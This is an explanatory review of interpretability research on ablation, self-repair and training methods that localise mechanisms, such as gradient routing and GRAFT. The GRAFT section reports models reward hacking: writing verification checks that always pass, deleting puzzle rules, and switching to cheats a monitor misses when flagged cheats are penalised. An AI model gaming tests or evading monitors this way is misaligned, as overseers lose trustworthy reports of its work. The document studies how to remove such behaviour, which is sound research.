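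They therefore varied the strength of the intervention. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Swapping the core's activation for its value on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the model's total effect on the verdict.

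Let m be the average of the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. The researchers set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation. At λ = 0, it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1, it has the partner's activation.

The experiment then nests a second intervention inside this one. With the core held at a given dose λ, the researchers replace a later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core is held at the matching dose. The amount by which this lowers the lead of the right verdict is the later component's contribution, E. For most components, E followed an approximately straight line:

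E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 has an average intercept of about −0.22 and a slope of −0.73. In the intact model, its contribution is −0.22 − 0.73 = −0.95, so it works against the right verdict. Removing the core's signal raises the contribution to −0.22, only because the neuron no longer has a signal to oppose. An ordinary ablation study would show a gain of 0.73, which researchers might mistake for compensation. If the signal is reversed, the same line gives a contribution of 0.51 in favour of the right verdict.

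Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 such components, mostly single neurons, and 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. The strength of the coupling, though not its sign, correlated with how closely the core's output matched the directions the later component reads, so the coupling is probably built into the weights.

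Their argument also changes how to interpret the usual ablation methods. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Mean ablation sets it to 2, which gives λ = 0 and removes the signal. Zero ablation gives λ = −2 on a true statement, which reverses and doubles the signal, and λ = 2 on a false one, which doubles it. Resample ablation gives λ = 1 or −1, depending on which statement supplies the replacement. The same fixed component would therefore appear to repair a different amount under each method.

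Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in a natural activation need not.

### Are the indirect-object backups counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the indirect-object circuit, where they swapped the activations of two name movers at different doses. Seven of the ten later heads that this could affect responded linearly, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, L11H10, had a curved response that became linear once the researchers also controlled L10H7. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that these two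 heads affect each other.

Five of the seven were heads that Ahmad and colleagues list as backup name movers. They conclude that the backup behaviour is the release of an existing coupling. This explains the timing convincingly, but the word "counterweight" blurs the difference between two cases. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers contribute less. The head may stop opposing the right name, or it may already support that name slightly and then support it more. The documented backups together added 0.57 to the correct name's lead in the intact model, so as a group they were already supporting it.

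An experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* helps reconcile the two accounts. The researchers turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured how much the lead fell when they also ablated a backup. The average fall grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase was almost linear, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups become active. The backups are real, in that they copy the right name, but they seem to be slightly active all along and to respond gradually.

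On the true-or-false task, a smooth curve predicted the response at intermediate doses much better than the straight line did. Outside the range from −1 to 1 the response levelled off, so the line gives little information about very strong interventions. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for components in general, because the task covers one kind of judgement at one token and the researchers chose components whose output visibly concerns truth or falsehood.

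### Faults in the measurement

Some apparent movement may come from the ablation code. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into one row. It then multiplies this row by an output matrix, which spreads each head's contribution across all 768 numbers in the residual stream. To ablate one head, a researcher has to set its 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed a slice after the multiplication, which removed part of every head's output instead of one head's whole output.

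Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on a simple copying task, in which GPT-2 small is given four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects measured for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The same comparison on DistilGPT2 gave a correlation of 0.001.

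This fault could easily produce a false case of relocation. A head that the researcher believes is off during training would keep most of its output and continue to learn. The researcher might later rank the heads with the same code and conclude that another head had taken over, even though the original had never stopped working.

The choice of score can mislead in a similar way. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right, so ablating a head could make it much less confident without changing its top answer. The other heads would then seem to have compensated completely if accuracy were the only measure. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct word, which falls when the model becomes less confident in that word, even if its answer stays the same.

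Even a correct ablation doesn't show that a head performs the task. With the corrected code, Huang's five highest-ranked heads had an average effect of 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads, on examples not used to choose them. But three of the five were in the first layer, where no head can do induction. In GPT-2 small, there was also no reliable evidence that the five mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The study used only zero ablation, so part of the effect may have come from giving the model activations that never occur in normal use.

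In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the choice between zero-ablation and mean-ablation changed the direction of the effect. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activations into separate features, and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zero-ablating one head in the same layer cut the feature's activity by 57 per cent, which suggested a simple circuit where that head drives the feature. But mean-ablating the same head raised the feature's activity by 7 per cent.

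The feature evidently depended more on the head's constant average output than on anything the head computed about a particular text. If someone zero-ablated this head and continued training, almost any component could learn to supply the missing constant. The feature would return, and it would look as if another component had taken over a mechanism that the head never had. This result comes from one layer of one model, and another feature, tested with a different head, fell by about 30 per cent under both kinds of ablation. Trying a second kind of ablation would have caught the problem in this case with very little extra work.

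### What frozen weights cannot explain

None of these experiments trained a model to recover from an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* kept all weights frozen, and the earlier studies changed activations within a forward pass. Ahmad and colleagues learned a small perturbation in one side test, but they used it as another way to disturb the model. Self-repair of this kind is complete the first time the ablated model runs on an input, so any improvement that appears only after further training must come from changes to the weights.

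The experiment by Lo and colleagues is hard to explain with backups alone. Pruning destroyed nearly all of DistilBERT's ability to classify names, and two epochs of retraining restored most of it. Working backups should have kept the score up immediately after pruning. The remaining neurons may still have held parts of the mechanism that a little training could reconnect, but they couldn't do the task without retraining.

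The indirect-object circuit is close to the opposite case. If the two names were the only possible answers, a fall in the lead from 2.57 to 2.29 would lower the correct name's probability from 93 to 91 per cent and raise the loss from 0.074 to 0.096, leaving very little for training to correct. If someone ablated the three name movers, continued training and then found the backups copying the name, they would mostly be seeing what the backups already did before the first update.

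If training continued, it would most naturally start with the backups, since they already attend to the right name and copy it. A counterweight such as L10H7 is less likely to become the replacement. L10H7 attends to a name mainly because other components have predicted that name, and then lowers the name's logit, so training would have to change both when it attends and what it writes. Rescaling can't become a replacement mechanism, so a large part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small doesn't indicate where a lasting replacement would form.

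A model with no working backup would be under more pressure to build a replacement, but would have less to build it from.

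## The case that training can keep a mechanism in a chosen place

Ordinary training does not favour one head over another that could do the same work. Researchers can change this by making the training signal depend on location. The simplest ways are to restrict which weights learn from which examples, or to freeze everything except the chosen components. Researchers can also score a head's attention directly, or penalise the model whenever it can perform the task without the chosen part. The evidence is best for methods that gather a behaviour into one part of the network so that researchers can delete it, because the deletion shows whether the behaviour depended on that part.

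### Deciding which weights learn from which examples

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the loss alone and change the gradients. The network makes its prediction as usual, with every component taking part. As the gradient then passes backwards from the loss towards the weights, the method multiplies it by a number α on each connection:

∂L/∂v = Σ α_vu · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

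Here v is the output of one component, and the sum runs over the components u that read it. Training is ordinary when every α is 1, and setting an α to 0 stops the gradient from passing along that connection. The researcher sets the α values separately for each example or each token, so text about viruses can train one group of neurons while other text trains the rest.

With gradient routing, solutions that had the same task loss still do, but the routing affects which of them training reaches, because a weight that gets no gradient from an example can't learn from it.

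In the simplest demonstration, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. Digits 0 to 4 could train only the first half of the code, and digits 5 to 9 only the second half. A separate decoder given only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default, since a network trained on only five of the digits also encodes the other five well enough to reconstruct them.

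For language models, Cloud and colleagues developed a procedure with three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch, and on text about the unwanted subject reduce or reverse the learning of the original neurons in those layers.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The researchers tested routing on a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They wanted a model that did badly on those stories and couldn't easily relearn them from 64 examples. When they labelled every forest story, leaving those stories out of training was the most robust method. When they labelled only some, routing did better than leaving out the labelled ones, although it also made the model worse at the non-forest stories.

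A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "influenza", and routed the gradients from these tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the loss on biology text with possible uses in weapons and on ordinary web text.

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
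|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons initially hurt the model slightly more on ordinary text than on biology. Biology was worse affected only after 32 steps of training on web text and 20 steps on two biology documents. The loss on biology was then 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. This is decent evidence that some of the biology knowledge had been in the deleted neurons, but an attacker would have far more than two documents to train on.

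The second row is more surprising, because the researchers never routed those tokens. They saw the same spread in another model, where they routed the gradients for the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that number came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a constant to the number made the model write about California.

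### Why unlabelled examples may end up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen region. Those features also improve predictions on related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

In the toy model, suppose the unwanted behaviour is an output of 1, and the researcher wants to keep path 1 and delete path 2. Both paths start at 0.01. A fifth of the examples have labels and train only path 2, while the others train both paths. On average, path 1 then grows at four fifths of path 2's proportional rate, and training ends with w₁ = 0.30 and w₂ = 0.70. Deleting path 2 therefore removes 70 per cent of the behaviour, although only 20 per cent of the examples had labels. If the researcher had dropped the labelled examples and trained path 1 on the rest, path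 1 would have learned the whole behaviour.

This happens because both paths contribute to the same prediction. A competing method in the forest experiment instead gave each layer two separate MLPs, one used only for labelled forest stories and the other for everything else. Deleting the first MLP raised the loss on forest stories only when all of them were labelled. When only some were labelled, the second MLP had to learn the unlabelled ones by itself, because the first was not used for them.

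Absorption also happens only if labelled and unlabelled examples need the same computation. If they need different computations, path 2 has no initial advantage on the unlabelled examples, which then train both paths equally.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applies the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer a module of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. According to Anthropic, training on virology text updates only the virology module, though the model can still use all its general knowledge. Developers can later delete that module, or leave it in for users they trust.

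### GRAFT and reward hacking

GRAFT uses the same approach for reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning cheats to get a high score. A developer can penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead used the monitor to choose which weights to update.

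They froze an existing model and added two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons alongside each MLP. The RETAIN adapter stays in the final model, and the FORGET adapter is removed. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks. Each attempt updates both adapters unless the monitor flags it, in which case it updates only FORGET, with double the usual gradient. The reward is the same either way, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. Some training is done with FORGET switched off, usually on tasks that offer no way to cheat, so that the model learns to work without it.

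In the toy example, doubling the labelled gradient would move the final split from 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.19 and 0.81. Adam would rescale away much of this difference, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the gradients as they were before routing.

In their main test, they trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by writing a check that always passed, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by changing the problem. The monitor caught only the first method.

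| Training method | Share of attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| No intervention | More than half |
| Penalty for flagged cheating | About 26%, by removing the rule |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, FORGET deleted | Close to 0 |
| Same adapters without routing, FORGET deleted | About 22% |

The last row is the most informative comparison because it used the same added neurons and the same deletion, but every attempt updated both adapters. Much of the cheating survived the deletion, so the routing was what concentrated the cheating in FORGET. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the final GRAFT model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the model had before training.

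However, this experiment can't show absorption, because the undetected kinds of cheating never became common enough to need absorbing. With GRAFT, the model learned to write checks that always passed and had little reason to try anything else. Ward and colleagues call this pre-empting exploration.

Six smaller environments are more relevant. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". When training penalized flagged words, the model switched to "indeed". Across the six environments, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method tested, including in some where the model had used undetected hacks throughout training. In these environments, the training with FORGET switched off did include a penalty for flagged cheating, so the monitor had some influence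 on the reward.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and a fifth of those had labels. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained only on honest attempts each cheated on roughly 30 per cent of tasks. The model with the same adapters but no routing cheated on roughly 80 per cent.

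Oddly, deleting FORGET left the model less likely to cheat than it had been before training, possibly because RETAIN had learned to counteract FORGET. The doubled gradient may have made the combined model too likely to cheat, and honest examples would then have trained RETAIN to reduce cheating. That effect would remain after FORGET was deleted. If so, part of the benefit came from RETAIN. Ward and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also ran only one seed per method, and the results were unclear without the prompt to cheat.

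They regard their own evidence for absorption as weak. Undetected cheating might train RETAIN less simply because FORGET has already made the cheating likely, which reduces the error for every weight. They call this inoculation. Both absorption and inoculation happen in the toy model, because path 2's growth shrinks the error and also gives path 2 a larger share of each later update. An adapter trained on labelled cheating and then frozen can provide only inoculation. GRAFT did better than such an adapter in the coding test, so inoculation probably isn't the whole explanation. However, earlier work on absorption had reported a clear difference in gradient size between the adapters, and exploratory measurements didn't find one.

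GRAFT can also put some of the abilities the model needs for its task in FORGET, because honest attempts train both adapters. Those abilities are then lost when FORGET is removed. In some settings the model cheats on every attempt, so there is no honest behaviour to reinforce. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as limited to small models and simple monitors. The researchers designed the monitors' blind spots, whereas a language model acting as monitor might fail less predictably.

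Labelled examples make a large difference. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to work without them by starting one adapter with a bias towards cheating and letting it absorb the rest. This suppressed about 63 per cent of the cheating, while methods that use labelled examples remove nearly all of it.

### Training only the chosen components

If every other weight is frozen, training can reduce the loss only by changing the chosen component. That change may still work by altering what frozen parts of the network do.

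Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used this approach to improve mathematical reasoning. They collected pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same word problem and looked for the token where the wrong one first went wrong. In one example, a sentence about absent pupils led to the right answer when the word after "but" was "the", but not when it was "no".

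To choose the components, they trained a mask with a value m for each attention component and MLP neuron. A value of 1 doubles the component's output and 0 leaves it unchanged. The mask minimises

−(logit of the better token − logit of the worse token) + λ Σ m

The second term keeps the selection small. The researchers then took up to 50 gradient steps that updated only the selected components. Accuracy rose by as much as 11.4 percentage points, and in one model this required updating only 1.59 per cent of the components. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

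The mask selects components whose output would help if it were stronger. This suits the purpose, but these aren't necessarily the components the model depends on. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that only these components could have produced the gain. Testing that requires training other components under the same conditions.

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) identified the heads that Llama models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. They then fine-tuned only those heads and the normalisation layers on 25 to 100 examples in each of four related languages. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of heads outside the circuit, chosen either at random or because their measured contribution opposed the right answer. They also fine-tuned all the weights.

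In the table, "knockout" is the share of Indonesian accuracy that the model lost when the researchers mean-ablated the heads. "New" is average accuracy across the four languages, and "topic" is accuracy on a different task, sorting texts by subject. All figures are percentages.

| Heads trained | Knockout, 1B | New, 1B | Topic, 1B | Knockout, 3B | New, 3B | Topic, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
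| None | – | 49.8 | 51.3 | – | 30.1 | 20.0 |
| Circuit | 52.8 | 54.4 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| Random, outside the circuit | 14.1 | 53.6 | 64.3 | 4.3 | 58.7 | 70.3 |
| Opposed to the right answer | 3.9 | 53.2 | 69.2 | 31.3 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| All weights | – | 55.3 | 12.2 | – | 60.1 | 5.0 |

The knockouts show that the selected heads mattered for the original task, yet training random heads elsewhere worked about as well. In the larger model, the random heads matched the circuit in the new languages and slightly exceeded it on topics, although ablating them had reduced the original model's accuracy by only 4.3 per cent. Nur'aini and colleagues attribute this to capacity recruitment, in which training uses heads that previously had little to do with the task. The same explanation fits Wang and Veitch's finding that random heads controlled truthfulness about as well as selected ones.

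A circuit is a reasonable place to train, but often not the only place that works. Training the circuit had the clearest advantage over training random heads in the smaller model, where it preserved more accuracy on topics and on recognising emotions. The large rise in topic accuracy complicates the comparison, since none of the models were trained on topics. They probably learned, in part, how to give an answer in the expected form, and many different heads might be able to learn that.

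These results are partly encouraging for someone who wants to install a mechanism. Almost any sizeable group of heads could produce the improvement with all other weights frozen, so researchers can choose the location that suits their needs. But once the other weights are unfrozen, the loss no longer favours those heads.

### Scoring attention instead of outputs

Another option is to include the desired internal behaviour in the loss. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for induction heads. The prompts contained four labelled examples, such as short reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review to label. An induction head helps if it attends to the example labels that match the right answer.

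Their method, Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT), never looks at the model's answer. For each head it takes the attention weights α from the last position and calculates

A × (attention to wrong labels) + B × Σ (1 − α for each correct label)

The loss counts only heads whose total attention to the labels already exceeds k/(k + log n), where k is the number of examples in the prompt and n is the number of tokens. For four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is about 0.46 if log is the natural logarithm. Gradients update only the matrices that determine attention, so what a head copies from a given position stays the same.

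Cho and colleagues trained on 512 examples per task. Average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 66.6 to 80.2 per cent in Llama3 8B and from 50.1 to 67.7 per cent in GPT2-XL. The following table compares ABFT with fine-tuning on the correct answers, both applied to compressed versions of the models. "Other tasks" are ones the model was not fine-tuned on.

| Model | Method | Trained task | Other tasks |
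|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | Before training | 66.0% | – |
| Llama3 8B | Correct answers | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama3 8B | ABFT | 72.5% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Before training | 72.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Correct answers | 78.3% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | ABFT | 78.2% | 67.2% |

ABFT did less harm to other tasks, but it sometimes performed much worse on the trained task, plausibly because it restricts the solution to induction heads.

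Supervising attention also has a loophole, because a head can reduce its penalty by attending less to all the labels. If its attention falls below the threshold, the loss no longer includes it. Cho and colleagues adjust A and B during training to keep the number of qualifying heads stable. An induction head must also copy the token it attends to, and supervising attention does not ensure this. Under HAPAX, some heads kept attending to the token to be copied but lowered its logit. ABFT makes this unlikely by freezing the copying matrices, but the same loss could allow it in a model where all the weights are trained.

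The induction heads also did not account for everything the trained models could do. When the right label was missing from the prompt, ABFT models still did better with examples than without them, even though their induction heads were almost inactive. The researchers suggest that another mechanism was passing on information from the examples. A loss on attention can therefore strengthen a chosen mechanism without making it the only one the models use.

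### Adding a part the model lacks

Competition from an existing path is much less of a problem when the model can't do the task at all. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, write small modules directly as weights and attach them to frozen language models. The work builds on *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model GPT-6 Astra could read and edit weights without running any training. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights in a small Qwen model, which stopped a fault that caused repetitive reasoning and raised the Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

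Papailiopoulos calls the added modules implants. Each performs a specific computation and stays off until needed, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until then. A calculator implant raised accuracy on multiplying four- or five-digit numbers from almost zero to 100 per cent. Several implants together raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's score from 41 to 55 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 13 to 35 per cent on a test of following instructions.

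Only the implants have changed in the model, so switching them off restores the original, and the whole difference in score is due to them. This resembles the toy model's case of an old path with limited capacity.

Papailiopoulos also trained models by reinforcement learning with the implants attached. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 80 per cent this way, compared with 68 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. The gain can't be attributed wholly to the implants, because the model's own weights could also change, and the implants' presence might have helped the model learn something that it could later do without them. Adding eight implants to a model that had already finished reinforcement learning raised its score from 68 to 83 per cent, so a gain of this size didn't require training the model and implants together.

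Training also changed how much the models used their implants. They learned when a partly broken implant was still useful, turned off others, and dropped one implant when a better one was available. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on results. The model keeps using the calculator as long as it works better than the alternatives, but if the model learned to multiply reliably by itself, the reward would no longer favor using the implant.

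### Penalising the alternative

To hold a mechanism in place even where the model has an alternative, the loss has to make the alternative costly. In the toy model, suppose the researcher wants path 2 to do all the work. The loss becomes

½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (λ/2)w₁²

and the two paths change as

dw₁/dt = 2w₁(1 − w₁ − w₂ − λw₁)

dw₂/dt = 2w₂(1 − w₁ − w₂)

Path 2 keeps growing until the output is correct. At that point the bracket for path 1 equals −λw₁, which is negative as long as any of path 1 remains. Path 1 therefore shrinks, which creates a small error, and path 2 grows to correct it. For any positive λ, the process ends only at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, provided that path 2 doesn't start at exactly zero.

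Unlike weight decay, the new term applies only to path 1. Starting from w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0.01 with λ = 0.1, path 2 reaches 0.5 after about 30 time units, close to the 28 it took when path 1 was off on a tenth of the steps. The times are similar because 1 − w₂ equals w₁ when the full output is right, so the loss on a step without path 1 is ½w₁². Targeted ablation during training is therefore nearly the same as this penalty, with λ equal to the share of ablated steps. Both also finish slowly, and path 1 needs about 460 more time units to fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

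A real network has no single number w₁ to penalise, and the researcher may not know every component that could perform the task. A more practical method is to ablate the chosen component and penalise any correct behaviour that remains. In the toy model the remaining output is exactly w₁, so the two penalties are equivalent. The new penalty seems to favour what the researcher wanted, a model that can't perform the task without the chosen component.

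But a model can satisfy it in another way. Suppose a later layer can learn to let path 1's output through only when path 2 is active. Let k measure this dependence. At k = 0, path 1 works independently, and at k = 1, it is blocked whenever path 2 is ablated. The intact output is still w₁ + w₂, while the output without path 2 is (1 − k)w₁. The loss is

½(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (λ/2)(1 − k)²w₁²

Moving the computation to path 2 brings this to zero. Setting k = 1 does too, but then any split between the paths gives zero, so the penalty removes one tie but still leaves these splits tied.

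Training can easily find the wrong solution. When it starts again from w₁ = 0.99 and w₂ = 0.01, with k = 0 and λ = 0.1, it ends with w₁ at about 0.97 and w₂ at about 0.03. Path 2 still does almost none of the computation, but ablating it drops the output from 1 to 0 because it has become a switch. The gate develops faster than path 2 because path 1 is already strong, which gives k a large gradient from the first step, while path 2 starts small and grows slowly. If the gate learns at a quarter of the speed, path 2 reaches about 0.65, so the result again depends on learning rates.

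In a language model, the chosen head might write the same signal on every input, and a later MLP might pass on another head's copied token only when that signal is present. Zero-ablating the chosen head would then stop the copying, even though that head does not locate the earlier token. Something similar may explain the repeated-phrase feature in Gemma-2-2B, which depended on the constant part of a head's output.

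If the penalty used mean ablation, it would apply in full to this version, because the chosen head's average output would keep the gate open and path 1 would go on working. A more selective switch could still avoid the penalty. If the head signalled only that a text contained some repetition, its average output over ordinary text might be too weak to open the gate. The head would then have learned to detect when copying is needed, while another head still found the token and copied it.

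Deleting an adapter in GRAFT could also remove only a switch that triggers a behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the puzzle-solving model already cheated on 4.7 per cent of attempts, so it could already write a check that always passed. FORGET may mainly have made it do so more often. Deleting FORGET would then reduce the cheating just as much as if the adapter held the ability to cheat, but that ability would remain in the frozen weights. This is acceptable if the aim is to change how often a model does something, but not if the aim is to remove knowledge of virology, which is why retraining the model after deletion is a much harder test than measuring its loss straight away.

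## Tests that would decide between these views, and what they imply for editing circuits

Ablating a component can remove an ability or only the mechanism that activates it, and a researcher has to know what the component computes to tell which. Researchers usually infer this from the inputs on which ablation worsens performance. If those inputs are too similar, researchers can misidentify what the component computes and then look for the wrong thing in other heads.

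### What the head computes

This happened with Maia-3, a transformer that predicts which move a human chess player will make. It has eight layers of eight heads and treats each square of the board as a token. Researchers were studying knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Head 5 in layer 5 looked like a fork detector, because ablating it lowered the logit of the forking move by 2.78 on average over 100 positions, while ablating any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14.

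But a knight made the move in every one of those positions. The researchers then tried 250 positions where a pawn forked the king and queen, and ablating the head barely changed the logit. They also tried knight moves that weren't forks. In the table, an "empty" attack is an attack the opponent can ignore, and a positive number means the head normally makes the move less likely.

| Move | Change in logit when the head is ablated |
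|---|---|
| Knight fork | −2.78 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Empty knight attack on a queen | +0.56 |
| Empty knight attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Empty knight attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Empty knight attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Bad knight move that attacks nothing | +0.78 |
| Bad knight move with a real threat | +0.27 |

The researchers concluded that the head raises the probability of knight moves that make real threats and lowers it for pointless ones. Some of this pattern may come from how they chose the moves. They counted a move as bad only if Maia-3 itself gave it a probability of 2 per cent or less. Several heads probably lower the probability of such a move, so removing any one of them would tend to raise it. The difference between knight forks and pawn forks is harder to explain this way.

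Suppose someone ablated this head, continued training and tested only knight forks. Another head might learn to favour the forks without learning to hold back pointless moves, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the whole mechanism had moved. To prevent this mistake, the test should include some inputs that require the supposed function but differ in everything else, like the pawn forks, and others that don't require it but are otherwise the same.

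The test for an induction head also has to cover both matching and copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them. A score that included what the head writes was better at finding those examples than one based only on where the head attends.

Even a large effect on the right task doesn't show that a head is specific to it. In Huang's study, the heads that mattered most for copying mattered only slightly more for copying than for arithmetic, and the difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 in a larger rerun.

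### One head or a community of heads

A correctly named mechanism may still be spread over more heads than the researcher ablates. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for groups of connected heads using only a model's weights. If one head writes to the residual stream through a matrix W and a later head reads through a matrix R, the strength of their connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

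The double bars denote the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C is high when the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. Wang linked the pairs of heads with unusually high C and divided the heads into communities with a standard clustering algorithm. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five of the clearest induction heads, although the algorithm used no information about behaviour.

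To measure induction, Wang gave each model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The in-context gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The table shows the percentage of this gain that disappeared when Wang mean-ablated different sets of heads. Both control columns give the median result for five random sets of heads, each the same size as the community.

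| Model | Heads in community | Five clearest induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
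| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The result is clear in GPT-2 small and medium, where ablating random sets of heads did almost no damage. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads did nearly as much damage as ablating the community, so Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. The community in Pythia-2.8B includes 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which left too few other heads in the same layers for a proper control, so half of each control set came from the community itself. Drawing the control from outside the community avoided this overlap, but those heads were in different layers. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, which is severe general damage.

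These ablations show that the five clearest heads are too small a unit, but not that every member of the community takes part in induction. In smaller ablations in GPT-2 small, ablating the main previous-token head removed 1.9 per cent of the gain, and ablating the 24 other heads that weren't among the five removed 13.5 per cent. Ablating all 25 together removed 72.9 per cent. Presumably some of the 24 can supply the same information as the previous-token head.

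If ablating two components together does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, this suggests that they can substitute for each other, as in an OR gate. Damage well below the sum can mean that they are steps in the same pathway, since ablating either one already disrupts it. It can also mean that one ablation brings performance close to its floor, so the second can't lower it much further.

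GPT-2 small is probably a better place to look for relocation than GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five induction heads raised the loss on the second block only from 0.20 to 0.62, so further training would have little to correct. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose from 0.21 to 7.65.

The heads that matter can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how Pythia-14M tells apart the meanings of ambiguous words. Ablating one head in layer 3 hurt performance earlier in training, ablating another hurt it later, and ablating both hurt it more consistently. A researcher who tested only one of them at the end might think the function had just appeared there.

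Random controls need repeating too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the original control set for Pythia 1B gave 36 per cent, but eight further random sets averaged 8 per cent. The researchers couldn't find a consistent reason for the high figure.

### Whether the location is stable

If task loss doesn't favour one head over another, retraining a model should reproduce the function but not its location. Most of the evidence is consistent with this. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every version of a model, but in different positions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a small transformer from five random starts, and the four runs that learned the task all developed the same kind of gate.

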